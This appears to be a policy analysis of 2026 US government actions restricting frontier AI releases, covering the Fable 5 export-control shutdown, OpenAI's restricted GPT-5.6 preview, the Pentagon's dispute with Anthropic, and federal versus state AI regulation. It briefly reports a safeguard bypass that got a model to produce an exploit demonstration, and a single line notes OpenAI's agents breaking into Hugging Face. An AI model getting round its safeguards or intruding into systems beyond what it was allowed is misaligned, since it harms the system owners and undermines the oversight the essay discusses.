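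Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and nobody objected.

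### The June 12 order

Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, Axios reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

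The two sides describe June 12 differently. Officials say they spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. One told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it. The accounts are partly compatible, since a long argument could have ended in an ultimatum, but they conflict over how much Anthropic knew about the government's concern before the deadline.

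Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but would comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

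### How dangerous the bypass was

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared foreign military intelligence services could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

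Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had simply asked what ordinary defenders ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar case.

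Anthropic has the better argument about the demonstration itself, because anyone with the same files could check whether weaker models do equally well. But officials had the wider concern that a method that beat the safeguards once might, with more work, unlock the abilities that had made Anthropic withhold Mythos in April. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, though it expected that somebody eventually would. The officials never published evidence that the Amazon method could be extended that far. Their suspicions about China were mainly about who had access to Mythos, and they could have dealt with those by shortening the partner list, as they had already done with the telecoms company.

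### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

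According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), the talks went better after Amodei stepped back and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were.

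Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Commerce negotiated these terms privately, so they give other developers little guidance.

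Anthropic published its own list of commitments, promising early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. It was already doing some of this, but the computing power and dedicated staff go beyond anything in Trump's June order.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks more harmless coding requests too. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weak.

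### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers because the government had asked. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, and it was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

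Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI started the preview on June 26 with around 20 companies. According to The Decoder, Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The company later described the process more mildly, saying it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI complied, but said in its announcement that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

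OpenAI's published test results made a weaker case for restriction than Anthropic's had made for Mythos. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found possible starting points for attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working attack. Sol therefore stayed below OpenAI's own critical threshold for hacking. Officials may have known more than OpenAI published, since it had shown them the models beforehand.

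CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post from a week earlier in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The White House was right about the law, since only Anthropic had needed a licence. OpenAI still waited for officials, and launched on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

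Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He didn't say what the changes were.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is older and has gone much further in court. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 4, 2026, Hegseth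 sent the two notices that labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

Two courts ruled on the notices and disagreed about Hegseth's motives. Judge Rita Lin struck one down in August, finding that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September and rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

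Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out how little the appeals court required to uphold the designation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. By Anthropic's account, the judges also excused Hegseth for skipping steps the law requires before a designation, because those steps would not have changed his mind.

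On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now the label stands, while CAISI, in another department, still has a testing agreement with Anthropic.

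### What the pressure achieved

| Pressure | Threat behind it | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to Anthropic on June 12 | Export controls | Kept Fable 5 on sale |
| Lutnick's letter that evening | Civil and criminal penalties | Took both models offline in under five hours |
| Request to OpenAI in late June | None stated | Replaced an open launch with a limited preview within days |
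| Pentagon's demand for new contract terms | Loss of military business and a risk label | Refused, then sued |

The government could change a release within hours or days, but asking was not always enough. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline only when it faced a formal order. It resisted the Pentagon more firmly, even though it says that dispute has cost it billions. This may be because it could recover from a few weeks offline, whereas accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant giving up two limits it had defended in public.

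These cases do not show that the restrictions made anyone safer. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique, but in its own tests it got the same results from other models that stayed on sale. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human red-teaming before its full launch, and the delay may have given outside testers time to find real problems. Altman's unspecified changes may also have helped. To judge the effect on safety, an outsider would need to know how often testers beat each model's safeguards before and after the talks, and whether the early customers used the extra days to repair their systems. The government and the companies have published little of this information.

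The cases do not establish a predictable rule either. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic notified the government and spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with it and others, but it still lost the model three days after release. The closest thing to a standard was an official's remark to Axios that any model at or above the Mythos level would have to go through the administration, but the official did not say how to measure that level. Kessler told Congress that his bureau's letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other departments. The review of GPT-6 Astra later in the year seems to have gone more smoothly, which suggests that officials and companies have learned how to deal with each other. But officials could change their approach without telling other developers.

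### Why OpenAI complied

OpenAI may have complied because it feared the treatment Anthropic had received. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an "implicit threat" to all future frontier models. The request to OpenAI came while Fable 5 was still offline, which fits this explanation. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning open access. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

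The other explanation is that OpenAI cooperated willingly. It had let the government test its models since 2024, supported the June order and asked for compulsory testing. It described the preview as voluntary, and Altman said that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". OpenAI may have thought a two-week delay was worth accepting for a working relationship with the officials who were then designing the framework.

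Each explanation probably accounts for part of what OpenAI did. OpenAI would very likely have shown officials the model and let CAISI test it without any threat, because it had done similar things before June. Letting officials approve its customers was new, and the company disliked it. The Information reported that Altman told staff the preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. That suggests he expected that refusing would delay the release, which is a mild version of the fear explanation.

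Several kinds of evidence would help show how much fear explains developers' cooperation. Records of the June calls would show whether anyone mentioned export controls to OpenAI. If a court ruled that Commerce could not restrict access to online models, it would help to know whether OpenAI still let officials approve its customers. The clearest test would be a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. If it faced no consequences and other developers kept cooperating, fear would look much less important.

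### Whether the government played favourites

Critics suspect that the administration punished Anthropic for its politics. Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon case. The Brennan Center adds that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions, though it does not link any donation to a decision about a model.

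The export-control case is weaker evidence of favouritism. Officials also restricted OpenAI, whose relations with Trump were much better, and did so before the launch. They had security reasons for distrusting Anthropic, including the telecoms company. The first complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little to gain from hurting it. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Officials say they asked Anthropic first, so OpenAI may have received a request and Anthropic an order only because the companies responded differently.

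Personal hostility could still have made officials less patient. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages", and it is hard to imagine officials giving a company they trusted only 90 minutes. The charge is well supported against the Pentagon, at least in the California case, but unproven against Commerce. House members have asked whether Commerce tested every model against the same standard, and an answer would do much to settle the charge. If GPT-5.5 could do everything described in the Amazon report and officials never examined the model, they would have trouble explaining why only Anthropic received a letter.

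A subtler kind of favouritism could affect AI developers' customers. Officials had a say in which companies got GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 first, with no published criteria and no way to appeal. A software firm left off the list could lose business to a competitor on it, even if officials meant no harm.

### Criteria, findings and expiry dates

The Atlantic Council's article proposes that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model that is already on sale. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Congress would then write them into law. The article suggests putting the criteria in the voluntary framework due in August, but officials kept that framework secret.

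Commerce could also publish a control under existing export rules. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could list those features in a category reserved for newly controlled items. Every developer would then face the same threshold, which would answer most of the complaint about singling out one company. It would not settle whether export law covers online access.

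The severity threshold is the hardest part to write. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. The scale looks sensible, but developers have a reason to give their own failures low scores, so CAISI or another independent body should do the scoring.

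The Atlantic Council's article also proposes that CAISI assess models and that BIS be able to restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The article concedes that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to a ban, so it recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. That would be difficult under Trump's order, because nearly everything CAISI learns about unreleased models comes from voluntary access.

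For emergency orders, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have shortened the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown, though it might have weakened the government's position in the talks. The written finding would have mattered more, because Congress would have had the evidence by June 14, four days before the House members wrote to ask for it, and Anthropic would have had something specific to contest.

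But requiring "ongoing harm" seems too strict. The rule would have blocked the June order, since nobody reported an attack using the Amazon method, and it would also block action against a model about to cause its first disaster. The FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk handles that case better. A new law should also specify what happens if officials skip the procedure. Otherwise, the appeals court's treatment of Hegseth's omissions suggests, judges may uphold an order on the ground that following the rules would have made no difference.

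## Whether an order lasts long enough to shape developers' plans

A developer deciding how much to spend on following a federal rule has to guess how long the rule will last. Biden's 2023 order is the best example, because it put duties on companies and his successor then revoked it. The Bureau of Industry and Security never finished the regulation that would have made the order's reporting duties routine.

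### The unfinished reporting rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's initial 90-day deadline, BIS sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models, according to the Federal Register (2024). BIS proposed a rule to make reporting regular that September, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS each quarter if it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a large computing cluster within the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report, a longer period than the order lasted.

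BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. That cost would have been tiny for companies that spend billions on training, so they had little reason to put off preparing for the rule in case it proved temporary.

The public had until October 11 to comment. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Trump took office about nine weeks later.

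### What the revocation cancelled

Trump revoked the 2023 order in a list of 78 orders and memoranda, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and doesn't mention AI. Three days later, the replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dealt with what agencies had already done under the 2023 order. If officials could not cancel an unwanted rule at once, they had to give companies every exemption it allowed in the meantime. Companies that received an exemption could therefore stop complying before the rule was cancelled.

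The legal powers behind the order survived. Biden's plan for reports on foreign cloud customers relied on a national emergency over hacking that Barack Obama declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the survey, also remained. A later president could probably send out a similar survey within weeks.

A formal regulation did not last any better. Biden's export control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The control on weights stayed in the regulations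 until BIS deleted it eighteen months later, but officials had instructions not to enforce it.

Some reversals came later, or came from the same administration that wrote the policy. Trump left Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure in place for six months before revoking it, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In March 2026 his Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Developers therefore have to plan for policy changes under the current administration as well as the next one.

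### How often presidents cancel orders

Most executive orders stay on the books, although the Atlantic Council's article on Fable 5 warns that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made". Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive action that lasts* (2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial ones. An order's chance of being revoked in the next presidential term averaged 11%, and was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) also linked an order's survival to how far later presidents disagreed with it.

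Lowande and Poznansky also thought that the kind of order affected whether it would be revoked. They counted an order as hard to undo if it directly released, moved or set aside government property or staff, for example by selling land. Later presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the Pentagon had given to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Pentagon had scrapped much of the equipment, and the National Guard in Michigan had blown up armoured vehicles for target practice.

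The AI orders are mostly in the easily undone group. The reports Biden wanted would stop once officials stopped asking for them, and the reviews under Trump's June 2026 order would stop once officials stopped taking part. The 11% average probably understates the risk, since it includes thousands of obscure orders that no later president had reason to review. The study also counts only formal revocations, so it would miss policies that officials quietly stopped enforcing.

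### Why companies invest less in a rule that may not last

Some federal contractors have faced this kind of reversal for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a requirement that contractors post a notice telling employees they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Contractors could adapt because a notice is easy to put up and take down.

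A developer that builds a secure facility for government testers can't get its money back if the next president ends the reviews. It may be sensible to wait, especially just before an election, when the developer will learn within a few months whether the rule will survive. Meanwhile, it can comply in ways that are easy to stop, such as lending officials a few engineers. Economists would expect this behaviour from any company facing an uncertain rule, but the effect on AI developers is hard to measure because they don't publish what they decided not to build.

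### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a new model ready and officials ask for 30 days with it before anyone else gets it. All the figures here are invented:

- Each day of delay costs $10 million in lost profit, so the full delay costs $300 million.
- If the developer refuses, officials may retaliate with export controls or by cancelling contracts, which would cost it $2 billion.
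- Cooperating is worth $100 million in goodwill and in help with finding flaws.

The developer should cooperate if the chance of retaliation is more than 10%, because $2 billion times that chance, plus $100 million, then exceeds $300 million. The table shows how the choice changes, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Expected cost of retaliation | Benefit of cooperating | Cost of delay | Better choice |
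| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% chance of retaliation | 500 | 100 | 300 | Cooperate |
| 10% chance | 200 | 100 | 300 | Either |
| 5% chance | 100 | 100 | 300 | Refuse |
| 25% chance, but the policy is as likely as not to end first | 250 | 50 | 300 | Either |
| 5% chance, and the review adds only five days | 100 | 100 | 50 | Cooperate |

In the fourth row, the developer expects an even chance that a new president will drop the policy before officials can punish or reward anyone. That halves the expected punishment and reward, so a developer that would clearly have cooperated no longer has a reason to prefer cooperating. In the last row, most of the review overlaps with the developer's own final tests, and the developer cooperates even though it hardly fears the government. Voluntary review is much more likely to survive a change of president if it takes little time.

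The result depends heavily on the $2 billion. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted nineteen days, which at $10 million a day would cost $190 million. Even if the developer were certain of that punishment, refusing would cost it $290 million, counting the lost benefits, while the delay would cost $300 million. So the threat works only if the developer fears something worse than nineteen days of lost sales. It probably does, because customers who lose a product they rely on may not come back, and Anthropic could not have known on June 12 how long the shutdown would last.

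Revocation matters even more for lasting investments. Say the developer expects three such releases, one a year, and cooperates each time. For $400 million it could build a secure testing facility that cuts the cost of each review from $300 million to $100 million. If the order survives all three releases, the facility saves $600 million, a net gain of $200 million. If a new president revokes the order after the first release, the facility saves only $200 million, a net loss of $200 million. The facility is therefore worth building only if the chance of revocation is below 50%. Above that, the developer does better to go through one slow review and wait for the election result.

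### What outlasts an order

The testing institute outlasted the 2023 order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre kept testing models for much the same dangers, Tom's Hardware reported. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre's agreements with developers also survived and now let it test models after release as well.

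A second body from the same period, the AI Safety Consortium, brought companies and universities together to work on measurement. It grew from about 200 members to 280, then went quiet. In May 2026 NIST relaunched it without "safety" in its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of its six new task groups covers chemical and biological security, which was among Biden's main concerns. But NIST has published no record of what the consortium achieved, so its survival may not mean much.

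An institution can keep its name and still lose its staff. In April 2026 officials fired the centre's director within days of his taking the job, for which he had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and was getting about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). All this happened without any revocation, but it would still have let down a developer that relied on the centre's published work.

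Benchmarks may last longer because they are useful to officials with very different policies. Whoever is president, the NSA will want to know which models are good at hacking, and a new administration could keep the classified benchmark while dropping the rest of the June 2026 order.

An order can also create its own supporters. *Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical model of presidential power, suggests that a president's action can endure by strengthening the groups that favour it and softening their opponents. OpenAI has already asked Congress to fund the testing centre and make it permanent. A developer that has paid to prepare for reviews has a reason to want its rivals reviewed too, though one that never prepared would have the opposite interest.

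Customers and insurers could keep a practice going without a government requirement. If banks began to ask for evidence of outside testing before buying a model, a developer would keep arranging tests after the order was revoked. A safety duty in a contract between two companies also remains enforceable, unless the contract ties it to the order. State laws may be the strongest support, since a president can't repeal them by signing an order. A developer that must publish its safety plans under one large state's law saves little by abandoning them when a federal rule ends.

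A federal statute would be firmer than an executive order. It would set a clear standard that companies could point to and courts could enforce, but the Atlantic Council's article concedes that a statute could not stop a future administration from acting differently.

### Why a short-lived order can still matter

A president's term is long compared with the time between AI model releases. Between May and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra. If Trump keeps the June 2026 order until he leaves office in January 2029, it will have been in force for more than two and a half years, long enough for several more generations of models. A team planning a release in three months does not need to consider what the next president will do.

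*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access, although providing it was voluntary.

Revoking an order also can't reverse some effects of a review. If early access to a model helps a hospital's software supplier fix a flaw, the flaw stays fixed, much as the police vehicles stayed scrapped. Officials keep what they learned from the tests, though that knowledge goes out of date as new models appear.

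This argument works best for release decisions and for rules that start quickly. It is weaker for secure buildings, trained staff and company procedures, which take longer to become useful. It also doesn't hold for Biden's reporting rule, which took longer to reach a first draft than OpenAI took to get from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Trump's officials finished their voluntary framework in about two months, partly because it imposed no duties and they did not have to ask for public comment, but the next administration could drop it just as quickly.

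## Whether Washington or the states should set the rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how developers handle catastrophic risks, and Congress has not. Trump has been trying since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but he has had modest results because the power to override state law belongs mostly to Congress.

### The case for one national standard

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, is one of the main advocates of a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the examples that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave in a debate on December 1, 2026. He said that some online safety laws make companies verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. States could also define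 AI products differently, so a company would have to work out which rules apply to it in each state. Schruers thinks the costs fall hardest on small businesses, and that some services might leave states where complying is too difficult.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption only a tenth as much as he assumes, and revenue shrinks in proportion, the $561 billion becomes about $56 billion. The estimate is therefore mostly a guess about how much state laws discourage AI use, which is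 the point in dispute.

One argument for federal rules is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training affects people in Texas who never voted for it. The White House made this argument in the legislative framework it sent Congress in March 2026, which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications" (text in AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Supporters of federal rules can also argue that state officials rarely see classified intelligence about what foreign hackers can do, and that reports on dangerous models are more likely to leak if many governments hold them.

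These arguments are stronger for some rules than for others. A developer can publish the same safety plan in every state, so complying with three similar disclosure laws takes little more work than complying with one. Conflicting rules about how to build or release a model would be a real problem, because a developer can't train a separate model for each state. California may be moving toward regulating how models are built or released. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If California could halt a model developed there, the whole country might lose access to it.

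### The case for letting states act

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work in sales at Google, defended the states on the same panel. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June already appears to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to a DLA Piper analysis cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

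Fiefia also argued that states stepped in because Congress had not. On June 16, 2026, he and 202 other state legislators asked Congress to drop the draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that the signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. They predicted that technology companies would also use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Fiefia works on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative in Vermont, and says such cooperation between legislators answers complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

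The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, accepts that Congress should lead. Its president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to pass a federal law that matches the strongest state protections instead of overriding them.

The two sides are closer on frontier models than on AI in general. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety. His own bill still included safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. That makes sense as a stopgap, which could be needed for a long time, since neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Supporters of a national standard see the same delay as a reason to hurry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation,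 said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### What the three state frontier laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

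New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper.

California's fines alone are a weak deterrent, since a developer could pay the maximum out of a few hours' revenue. The state laws probably matter more because they make a company's promises enforceable. A company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it has broken the law in California, whereas breaking the 2023 White House commitments would only have embarrassed it. But the attorney general can only enforce what the framework says, and a company can still write an undemanding one.

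California's rule on incidents also has a large gap, because it counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act doesn't have this gap and sets a shorter deadline, so replacing California's law with the federal bill would make the rules on incident reporting stricter.

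### Federal attempts to override state law

Republicans first tried to stop state regulation by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2025, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). He signed the executive order on state AI laws on December 11.

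According to the text in the Federal Register, Trump gave his officials five main tasks:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state laws naming the "onerous" ones.
- **Money.** Commerce was to deny states on that list part of their federal broadband grants, the part meant for uses other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that agreed not to enforce it while they received the money.
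- **Existing federal powers.** The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways to displace state laws under statutes they already administer.
- **A bill.** Two of Trump's advisers were to write a proposal for Congress.

Trump named one state law in the order, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results. He did not mention the frontier laws, but he told Commerce to list laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, a description that could easily cover a law like SB 53. He also said the proposed bill should not override state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

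The White House published its proposal on March 20, 2026. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, from burdening the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it, and from punishing developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their zoning powers. The proposal also asks Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator. On frontier models, it asks only that security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and plan for the risks, including by consulting developers. If Congress followed the proposal, it would remove the state frontier laws without putting any safety duty on developers in their place. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

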